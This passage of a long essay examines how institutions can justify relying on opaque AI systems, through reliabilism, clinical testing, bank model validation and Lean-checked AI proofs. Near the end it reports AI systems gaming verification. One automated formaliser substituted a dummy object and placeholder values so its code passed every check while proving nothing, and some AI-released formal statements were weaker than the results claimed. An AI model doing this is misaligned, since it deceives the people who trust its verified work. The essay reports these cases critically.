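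A reader commenting on Schliesser's essay asked whether a mountain bike, a refrigerator and the pasteurising of milk were opaque too, since the reader didn't know how any of them worked. They are opaque to that reader on Humphreys's definition, which makes the concept look trivial. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on circumstances. The owner of a bicycle does not normally have to defend its welding to anyone, but the manufacturer may have to, and its engineers can usually trace a broken part back to the fault.

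Another reader understood the question as whether the relevant experts can work out why something failed. That test is useful, but it leaves out the responsible person and their deadline: an officer who must sign today isn't helped if experts find the fault a year from now.

Human experts are a harder case, because responsible people depend on them constantly. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence, as Almassi (2007) recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but he lacked the time and the intellect to do it for all. Similarly, a minister who approves a bridge because a structural engineer says it will stand has to answer for the bridge but can't survey the calculations in time, so the engineer's work is opaque to the minister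 on Schliesser's definition. Schliesser accepts this. When the philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that much of the opacity in relying on language models is the same kind as in relying on experts, Schliesser agreed and called it part of his argument.

Governments had this problem long before computers. In *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), Rousseau contrasted a father, who can see everything in his household for himself, with the head of a state, who "sees hardly anything save through the eyes of others". Schliesser treats this as opacity in his sense. A ruler who can't survey the population appoints officials to do it, but can't survey the officials either, and any inspectors sent to watch them would also need watching.

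The person in charge of a process can understand it even when the people carrying it out do not. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating large mathematical tables among many people, each of whom needed to understand only their own step. Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating machines, described the scheme in 1832 and used it as a template for his own. As Schliesser points out, a master mathematician could in principle check every step and see how they fitted together. He contrasts this with Adam Smith's remark that the number of people who help to supply even a day-labourer's belongings "exceeds all computation".

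Prony's workers produced their tables from very simple sums, following a plan that mathematicians understood, so a checker could compare each step with the plan. A layered network also consists of very simple sums, but training produces its weights without any such plan. Even a master mathematician who checked every sum would have nothing to compare the weights with.

### Whether AI is special

Humphreys and Schliesser disagree about whether AI adds anything new if ministers and monarchs have always been in the officer's position. Humphreys granted that computing somewhat resembles research so large that no single scientist understands all of it, but he thought the sources of the opacity were very different. He argued that before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the path from theory to application in a way that made its details completely inaccessible to humans. Schliesser thinks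 language models make an old governance problem worse but don't create a new kind.

Some officials regard machines as more transparent than people. *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes a passage from *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book about American public services. Technologists and administrators told Eubanks that nobody can know what a welfare caseworker is thinking without using big data to find patterns in the caseworker's decisions. She found this deeply troubling.

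Some psychological research does support the officials. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice, and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. Müller mentions an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that people apply a double standard when they ask machines for more transparency than humans can offer.

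Still, a person who gives a reason also takes on a commitment to act consistently with it. When a caseworker cites forged payslips as the ground for a refusal, colleagues will object if that caseworker ignores the next forged payslip. People seem to keep to such commitments. In follow-up experiments, those who had explained a choice they never made went on to make that choice when asked again. A stated reason can therefore be wrong about how a decision was made and still be a good guide to how the person will decide next time. A separate program that writes explanations for a fraud score has no such effect on later scores, because its explanations do not change the weights that produce them.

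This difference is real, but it helps later claimants more than the woman the officer has already refused. She wanted to know what happened in her own case, and she can't learn that from a caseworker's new resolve to be consistent. The difference is also smaller for a language model than for a bare score. The reasons a model writes become part of its input, so its later output in the same conversation may well be consistent with them. The reasons don't carry over to the next claimant unless someone puts them into the model's instructions.

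The caseworker's hunches may also have a better origin than a fraud model's weights. Experienced professionals often can't say why they are sure of something, but the habit behind their judgement may have begun as a rule that a teacher explained and colleagues tested, though prejudices can become habits in the same way. The model's weights also come from human judgements, through the labels on old requests, but the reasons for those labels aren't in its training data.

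People can also question a human judgement, as Marwala notes. A language model will answer questions too, but Schliesser points out that it can't observe how it works any better than its users can. However, if the model writes out calculations that an engineer can check, the minister can justify approving the bridge.

D. S. Battistoli, another commenter on Schliesser's essay, argued that the real difference between an office and a language model is whether anyone can find out afterwards why it did what it did. A ruler can send an auditor to investigate an office, and although witnesses may lie or forget, the auditor can in principle find the answer. Battistoli wrote that no such auditor exists for a language model or, as far as anyone knows, can exist.

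Battistoli's own example shows that this goes too far. Amazon trained a system on its employees' old CVs and later performance, to learn what to look for in new recruits. By Battistoli's account, the company found that the system marked applicants down for terms that referred to womanhood and favoured words like "conquered". So somebody had audited the system with some success, but Amazon could not remove the fault however often it retrained the system, and it finally gave up the project. Schliesser did not want to rule out that future methods will make the steps inside language models easier to audit. The chess researchers who taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts had already made a start on this with another kind of network.

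How opaque a process is depends largely on the kind of system. A commenter named Jonathan, who works in operations research, explained that an expert can examine a traditional mathematical model and show how the inputs combined to give a result. With an ordinary machine-learning model, the expert has to rely on statistics about its performance, but its makers did train it to answer one specific question. The makers of a language model first train it to predict text and then tune it towards goals they may not disclose, and they can change the product without warning. An office that replaced its fraud score with a language model would know less about the system it relied on, even though staff could converse with the new one.

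Schliesser's most practical worry is about learning from failure. Air crash investigators sometimes collect all the recoverable wreckage in a hangar and reverse engineer the cause from the damage. If a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be able to show that its output played a part, but may be unable to tell with confidence which instructions or internal states caused that output. Language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and Schliesser wonders whether anyone could build one at a reasonable cost. He concludes that institutions will learn less from their errors.

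He may be underrating one advantage software has over a turbine. If the office has kept the old version of its model, engineers can run it again with a different postcode and see whether the score falls, and they can do this thousands of times. Nobody can do that with a wrecked engine, or with a retired official who remembers the case. But the test shows only whether the postcode mattered, and the engineers have to think of trying it.

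Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures. Smith noted that when investigators cannot rule out a factor as the cause of a plane crash, this alone can be sufficient reason to safeguard against it in future. An office could likewise stop its model from using postcodes on suspicion alone, though Amazon's experience suggests that other details in the file may carry the same information. With a language model, the office would have far more factors to suspect, including the wording of the request, the data its makers used and any instructions they added, and it could not guard against all of them.

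## When a good track record justifies relying on an opaque system

An institution that can't follow how a system reaches its outputs can still find out how often they are right. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, thinks no other measure is available for such a system, and compares its user to a child who stays away from a hot stove because a parent said so. The child avoids a burn without understanding heat, much as patients benefit from medical advice they could not have worked out themselves. But Ferreira assumes the guidance is good, whereas a benefits office has to establish that its fraud score is good and then decide whether that is enough to justify refusing someone money.

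### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilists are philosophers who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman, who developed the best-known version, used the example of an espresso machine. If a good machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine doesn't make the next one likely to be good.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On their view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results, without anyone having to survey its steps, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

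In Goldman's version, people can be justified in a belief without having any idea that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek thought this fitted science badly, because scientists put so much effort into checking their methods. They added that anyone who calls a method of checking reliable must be able to give reasons for saying so, and admitted they could not say where this chain of reasons ends. The extra demand suits institutions, because an officer who relied on an untested fraud score would have nothing to tell a tribunal about it, even if the score happened to be excellent.

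Evidence that a simulation is reliable can come from four sources. Developers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can see whether differently built models agree. They can also look at whether the methods have succeeded or failed elsewhere. Finally, experts may vouch for the simulation, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence on its own because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

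Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to learned systems and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

1. Technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and how well the system copes with unfamiliar cases.
2. Scientific practice, or how well the system's categories and assumptions fit what experts know about the subject.
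3. Social assessment, in which other people test the system, try to replicate its results and argue about whether to accept them.

A benefits office that looked only at the first type could miss a serious fault. If staff had labelled honest mistakes on old forms as fraud, the system could predict those labels very accurately and still be wrong about who was cheating.

Durán himself gives a cautionary example, a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.954. Durán treats this as roughly 95% accuracy, but AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence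 that the original result was not a fluke of the training.

Durán argues that the output still gives nobody a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as crime depends on law and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any accepted theory of either. Durán adds that this holds however accurate the network is, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that defines reliability as being right most of the time. Durán could give the better reply that reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases. A high score on one collection of photographs is, by itself, weak evidence of that tendency.

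Durán acknowledges that the theory has no rule for weighing the indicators against each other. Two offices could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence about the same system.

### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has long relied on treatments that no one could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) develop an argument that the philosopher Alex London based on this history in 2019. London described medical knowledge as often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors know that patients who take a drug tend to improve, but they may have no theory that predicts this and may not know the mechanism.

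They accept the drug anyway because of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives it and who receives something else. If enough people take part, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a large difference in their health is probably due to the drug. London argued that learned systems have the same three features and that people should also judge them by careful testing.

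Trials have managed medicine's unknowns well in practice, which is a reason to try something like them elsewhere. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that this success does not prove that testing will work for AI. Borrowed strategies sometimes fail. In the 1860s, for example, Lord Kelvin championed a theory that treated atoms as vortices, and physicists eventually abandoned it.

Software differs from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. A tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as the one in the trial, but an office that retrains its fraud model has a new model, and the old test results may not apply to it. Learned systems can also succeed by using shortcuts. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) cites the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so would have passed any test in which only the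 wolves stood in snow.

A trial also measures whether patients get better, while most tests of AI measure only whether the output is correct. A system could detect a disease accurately but too late for anyone to treat it. To follow medicine's example fully, a hospital would have to compare the health of patients treated with and without the system.

### What 3,000 tests without an error can show

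Suppose that a benefits office tests a system on 3,000 requests. It draws them independently and at random from the kind that the system will handle, it knows the right answer to each, and the system makes no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that the office can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time:

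$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. If the system makes a million decisions a year, as many as 1,000 could be wrong. The true number might be far lower, but the test can't establish that.

Even this limit holds only if future cases resemble those in the test. Suppose a tenth of next year's requests come from people with a kind of job that did not appear in the test, and the system gets 5% of these wrong. That would add 5,000 errors that could not be predicted from the 3,000 clean results.

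Failures like this have happened. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, one of its measurements was too large for the space the software allowed, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán (2025) reports in *Beyond transparency*, the preprint of the later chapter, that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States. But in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement. The doctors could have been wrong, but the American results could not show whether they were.

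Durán replies that a system is reliable under certain conditions, and that users should stop relying on it when those conditions lapse. If a face-recognition system has worked well on uncovered faces, border guards should stop relying on it when travellers start wearing masks. They can resume when the masks come off or when the developers have adapted the system and shown that it works. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the change, and a mask is unusually easy to see. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a system that detects COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among people who have it. Doctors who didn't know which symptoms the system used could hardly anticipate the problem, so they would need to keep testing the system on fresh cases.

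Errors can also cluster. Suppose that 2% of claimants, or 20,000 people in a million, have paperwork that looks unusual, and that all 1,000 errors fall on them. The average error rate is still one in 1,000, but for this group it is one in 20. The original test would have included only about 60 of them, and there is nearly a 5% chance that all 60 results would be correct. To bring the upper limit on this group's error rate down to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 tests from the group, which would take about 150,000 requests if it kept sampling at random.

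In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) therefore include separate results for relevant groups in a checklist of what developers should report. They also ask what would trigger a new evaluation after an update.

The sum also depends on the office knowing the right answers. If it refuses an honest claimant and she doesn't appeal, it may record the refusal as a success. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reduces this problem by having staff review flagged and randomly chosen requests without knowing which are which, although they can still misjudge either kind.

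### From the average to the person

High average accuracy is still a strong reason to defer to the system. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the system is right 95% of the time and an officer 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23% of cases: the system will be right in 19% and the officer in 4%. With no other information, the officer should side with the system every time. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the view that people should go further and let such a system's output replace their own reasons altogether.

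Lange rejects this view because the officer may have other information. Suppose a claimant's address appears on three earlier claims, which raises her score, but the officer knows that the address is a women's refuge. The 95% figure is an average over all claimants, most of whom do not live in refuges. Once the officer knows about the refuge, the average is no longer the best guide to this case.

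Lange proposes that people defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four conditions holds: the case lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is hard to apply to an opaque system, but an office can make it easier by giving officers a list of the facts the system receives. If the list includes addresses but nothing about who runs the building, the officer can be fairly sure that the system has not already taken the refuge into account.

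The officer in the original case has only a score of 0.93 and an inconclusive file, so under Lange's rule the officer should defer to the system if it is good enough. Deferring means believing that the request is probably fraudulent, which doesn't settle whether the officer may refuse it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a reliable system can justify a doctor's belief, but that this is necessary rather than sufficient to justify the doctor in acting. If the score is accurate, seven of every 100 people who receive it are honest. Acting on it may be tolerable if those seven wait a day while someone telephones an employer, but much less so if they can't pay for food. The claimant may also be owed a reason specific to her case, which an average can't provide.

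### Rare errors that do great harm

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, objected in a 2020 talk that reliabilists count errors without considering how bad they are. Suppose a face-recognition system nearly always identifies the right suspect but once picks out an innocent person. The error hardly changes the system's success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be serious enough for people to withdraw their judgement that the system was reliable.

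Durán accepts that this is a real problem and begins by separating random errors from systematic ones. An error that disappears when investigators rerun the system under similar conditions may have been bad luck, but one that recurs probably means something is wrong with the system. This test helps less with a typical fraud model, which gives the same score whenever someone replays the same request. Almost all of its mistakes will recur, including those any imperfect system would make.

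The harder case is an error caused by a circumstance nobody anticipated. NarxCare, a system that American doctors use to assess the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán suggests that doctors could keep relying on the system if they checked the medical history of anyone it flagged. Such checks would be necessary only where a mistake would be serious.

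This policy seems right, but it gives Humphreys much of what he wanted. The doctors would be relying on NarxCare together with a person who looks for innocent explanations, rather than on NarxCare's track record alone, and the hospital would need evidence that the combination works.

### Simpler models and the link to the world

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions can often avoid these problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin disputes that people must generally give up accuracy to get a model they can follow, especially when the data consists of meaningful facts such as age or number of previous offences. For example, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score that some American courts use.

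Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and when they do, some of them will probably be simple. A simple model also makes certain mistakes easier to catch. If the officer can see that a shared address accounts for most of the score, they will immediately think of the women's refuge.

Rudin's argument is less persuasive for photographs, speech and long documents, where simple models usually do much worse. Insisting on a simple model in those cases can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a simple model is right 93% of the time and an opaque one 95%, the simple one makes 20,000 more errors in a million decisions. But a benefits office mostly has the kind of data for which Rudin expects simple models to do well. It should at least build one and compare it with the opaque system before claiming to need that system.

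Following a model's arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model is any good, however. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a lack of scientific evidence linking a model to what it is supposed to represent limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. Sullivan contrasts a network that recognises skin cancer with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both are complex, but doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, while there is far less evidence linking faces to orientation.

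Sullivan's distinction is about understanding, but it also applies to reliance. We have more reason to expect a system's success to continue if independent evidence explains why its inputs should matter. Wu and Zhang's network, which classified people as criminals from photos of their faces, lacked such evidence, and would have been no more credible with two weights instead of millions.

Sometimes nobody can compare the output with the truth. Astronomers who image black holes have only sparse data from a handful of telescopes, and many different images would fit it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can still use opaque learned methods, but should trust them only where other methods provide independent checks, and that with such checks there is little need to make the learned methods interpretable. An officer who calls an employer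 about a suspicious payslip is making the same kind of check. Mathematicians can get a stronger check when a system supplies a formal proof that a computer can verify.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that used patients' records to warn of it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although its details were proprietary and little independent evidence about it had been published. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

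*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, about two-thirds. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to investigate about eight of them to find one case.

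Part of the gap may have come from different ways of deciding which patients had sepsis. The result also came from only one hospital, and the model may have done better elsewhere. But a hospital that had relied on Epic's figures could not have known which result to expect on its own wards. Epic later revised the model. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the model among several cases in a study of how hospitals and suppliers leave it unclear who is responsible for clinical AI, including its validation.

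### Who does the measuring

Banks faced a version of this problem before modern AI, because they use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which divided model validation into three parts. Validators assess whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. They monitor it in use and compare it with alternatives. They also compare its forecasts with what happened, preferably over a period whose data the developers did not use to build it.

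SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validators should generally not be the model's developers or users. All of this applied to purchased models too, although a bank might see less of how they worked. A hospital that followed the same practice would have tested Epic's model on its own patients before relying on its alerts.

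The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance as risk-based, so banks should put more effort into models that could do more damage. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance still emphasises independent challenge, documentation and the oversight of suppliers. It is not binding, however, and RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

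Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* also notes that the guidance does not apply to generative AI or to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, though it does apply to other AI models. A bank's validators would therefore use it for a neural network that scores loan applications, but not for a language model that writes recommendations on the same applications.

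A bank's internal validators still work for the bank, but some companies that make leading language models also let outsiders do part of the measuring. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, have tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let independent evaluators work inside the companies, much as regulators station examiners inside large banks.

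These evaluators can see far more than a customer who has only the developer's published figures. But they work under agreements with the companies they assess and don't have a bank examiner's legal powers. They also can't supply a track record for every way customers use a model. A benefits office that used a language model to judge claims would still have to test the model on its own claimants, and repeat the test when the supplier changed the model.

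## Answers that can be checked without being understood: AI proofs in mathematics

A bank or a hospital has to judge an opaque system by how often it has been right. Mathematicians can often check the individual answer, even if they know nothing about the system that found it. If someone claims that 8,633 is not a prime number because 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone who can multiply can confirm this without knowing how the person found the factors. The factors are a certificate, which is information that comes with an answer and lets others check it without trusting its source.

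A proof also lets people check harder claims, as long as someone can work through it. A correct proof justifies its theorem even if nobody can retrace how an AI system found it, and even if running the system again would produce a different proof or none at all.

### A proof too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They argued that if some map needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. They then showed that no arrangement on the list could occur in a smallest such map. People could follow the general argument, but the list had well over a thousand entries, and only a computer could finish checking them.

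The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, reading it from beginning to end and seeing that each step followed. Nobody could survey this one. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because they trusted that the machine and its program had worked properly, much as a chemist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant letting experimental evidence into mathematics.

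Mathematics already depended on trust before AI proofs. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced the proof as complete in 1983, but one part was missing until two of them supplied it in 2004, in more than 1,200 further pages.

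In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof consisted of some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computations. In response, Hales started a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a computer could check line by line, which his team completed in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done this for the four-colour theorem in 2005. Mathematicians still relied on a computer, but they now had to trust one small general-purpose checker instead of programs written for a single problem.

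### What a proof checker guarantees

The best-known checker today is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians have embraced it more widely than any other proof assistant. A user writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, all the way back to a few axioms.

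The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever the author's reputation. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long proof about a famous magic squares problem to a number theory journal. The reviewer declined to look for an error, because long proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested using Lean. Fukui had never written any Lean and had AI agents type most of the code. Formalising the last step meant separately stating a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and Fukui then saw that the manuscript did not prove it.

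A faulty kernel could accept a false proof. This worry became practical in 2026, when AI agents turned out to be very effective at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, as de Moura acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The remedy is to run each proof through several kernels written by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug. One new kernel, con-leche, has a formal proof that nothing it accepts leads to a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the kernel and that proof under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

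More kernels do not help if the formal statement is wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Translated from Lean's language, it reads

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This formula looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ give a counterexample. Lean still accepts the formula as a well-formed statement.

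A false statement has no valid proof, so the mistake will probably come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, because its proof will still pass the check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily be misled.

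No program can fully settle whether a formal statement matches the original, because the original is in ordinary language. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two partial tests. It tries to prove well-known facts about each new definition, since a definition that makes them unprovable is probably wrong. It also has one AI agent translate the formal statement back into English so that another can compare it with the original. Such tests are useful because formal statements can be long. A recent formal version of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

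### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant, so the exponent creeps back towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. It showed that for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least

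$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

such pairs. Erdős's grid amounts to a simple number system, the numbers $a + bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. The model replaced it with a sequence of ever more complicated number systems and used known results to show that they supplied enough unit distances.

People accepted this proof by reading it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then published a shorter version with their reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail but would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Even within this group, then, some acceptance rested on trust in colleagues. Victor Wang,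 another of the nine, thought the checking had gone smoothly partly because the complete argument fits into a few pages.

The nine also understood the proof well enough to improve it. Will Sawin saw that a single prime number could replace the many primes the model had used. The shorter version gives an explicit $\varepsilon$ of about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, and *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon improved on the result.

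But they could not fully retrace how the model had found it, although the proof's validity does not depend on that. The model had chosen one family of number systems where a slightly simpler one would have worked, and the only hint the nine found as to why was a passing remark in its chain of thought about possible "nuisances". Other readers have less information, because the document OpenAI published, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a rewritten summary.

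Attempts to put the disproof into Lean went less smoothly. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this with an automated system, but Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacked nearly all the number theory required. The system replaced a number system with a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code passed every automatic check but proved nothing about the real objects. The run stalled when later steps needed properties the dummy lacked.

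*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that another team completed a formal version, but only by assuming the two deepest number-theory results without proof. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, whose system also takes cited results as given, defend this practice by comparing it to peer review, in which referees do not normally recheck the theorems a paper cites. The comparison is fair if the assumptions are stated openly. By the end of June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had guided ChatGPT to a complete version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

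Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warned that the success did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. She expected that convincing people would often be easier for AI than producing a correct argument. Later evidence supports her. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewing system that found substantial mistakes, confirmed by human experts, in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Each preprint claimed to solve a central research problem. The mistakes do not necessarily invalidate the results, but OpenAI's own models had missed them.

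### Yang–Mills and the committee

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that the theory was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that it was. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to assess it. They had not asked for the proof and decided to check it before letting anyone else see it.

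Mathematicians pressed the committee to publish. In early November, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version within a week, while the 1,147 pages of ordinary text would have to wait. The critics had a good point, because a certificate should let outsiders check a proof without trusting anyone's word, but while the files stayed private, nobody else could run the checker and outsiders had to trust five people.

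Still, the committee found a problem that the checker could not. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer had settled whether the formal proof was valid, and that the harder question was whether it proved the announced theorem. At first it did not, because OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

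The committee accepted the result because a computer had checked the proof and the committee itself had checked the statement. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers do not test for. On 25 November the committee released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed. The argument was not yet widely understood, and the committee was recruiting experts and planning meetings to help other scientists follow it.

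### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude, consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean. The only accompanying text was a four-page note, in which Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. He could not have taken a colleague through the proof.

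Others accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. Dozens of people had rebuilt the code on their own machines. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, posted his checks as he ran them. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 files that compiled without errors and main theorems that depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written kernel checked the entire proof in under half an hour.

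Claude had helped to write the proof, had written the con-leche kernel, and had helped Sutherland run his checks, which would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker. Lean's official kernel and several third-party kernels, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

The statement caused little trouble because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and two programs confirmed that it was the statement Alpöge had proved. The Yang–Mills committee had no such statement to start from, which is probably much of the reason it needed weeks.

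Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Within five days a rewritten version had cut the code to 112,827 lines, according to Fukui, and someone had written a 265-page guide for human readers. But the guide reduces the central step to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. At the end of November, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but did not yet fully understand why.

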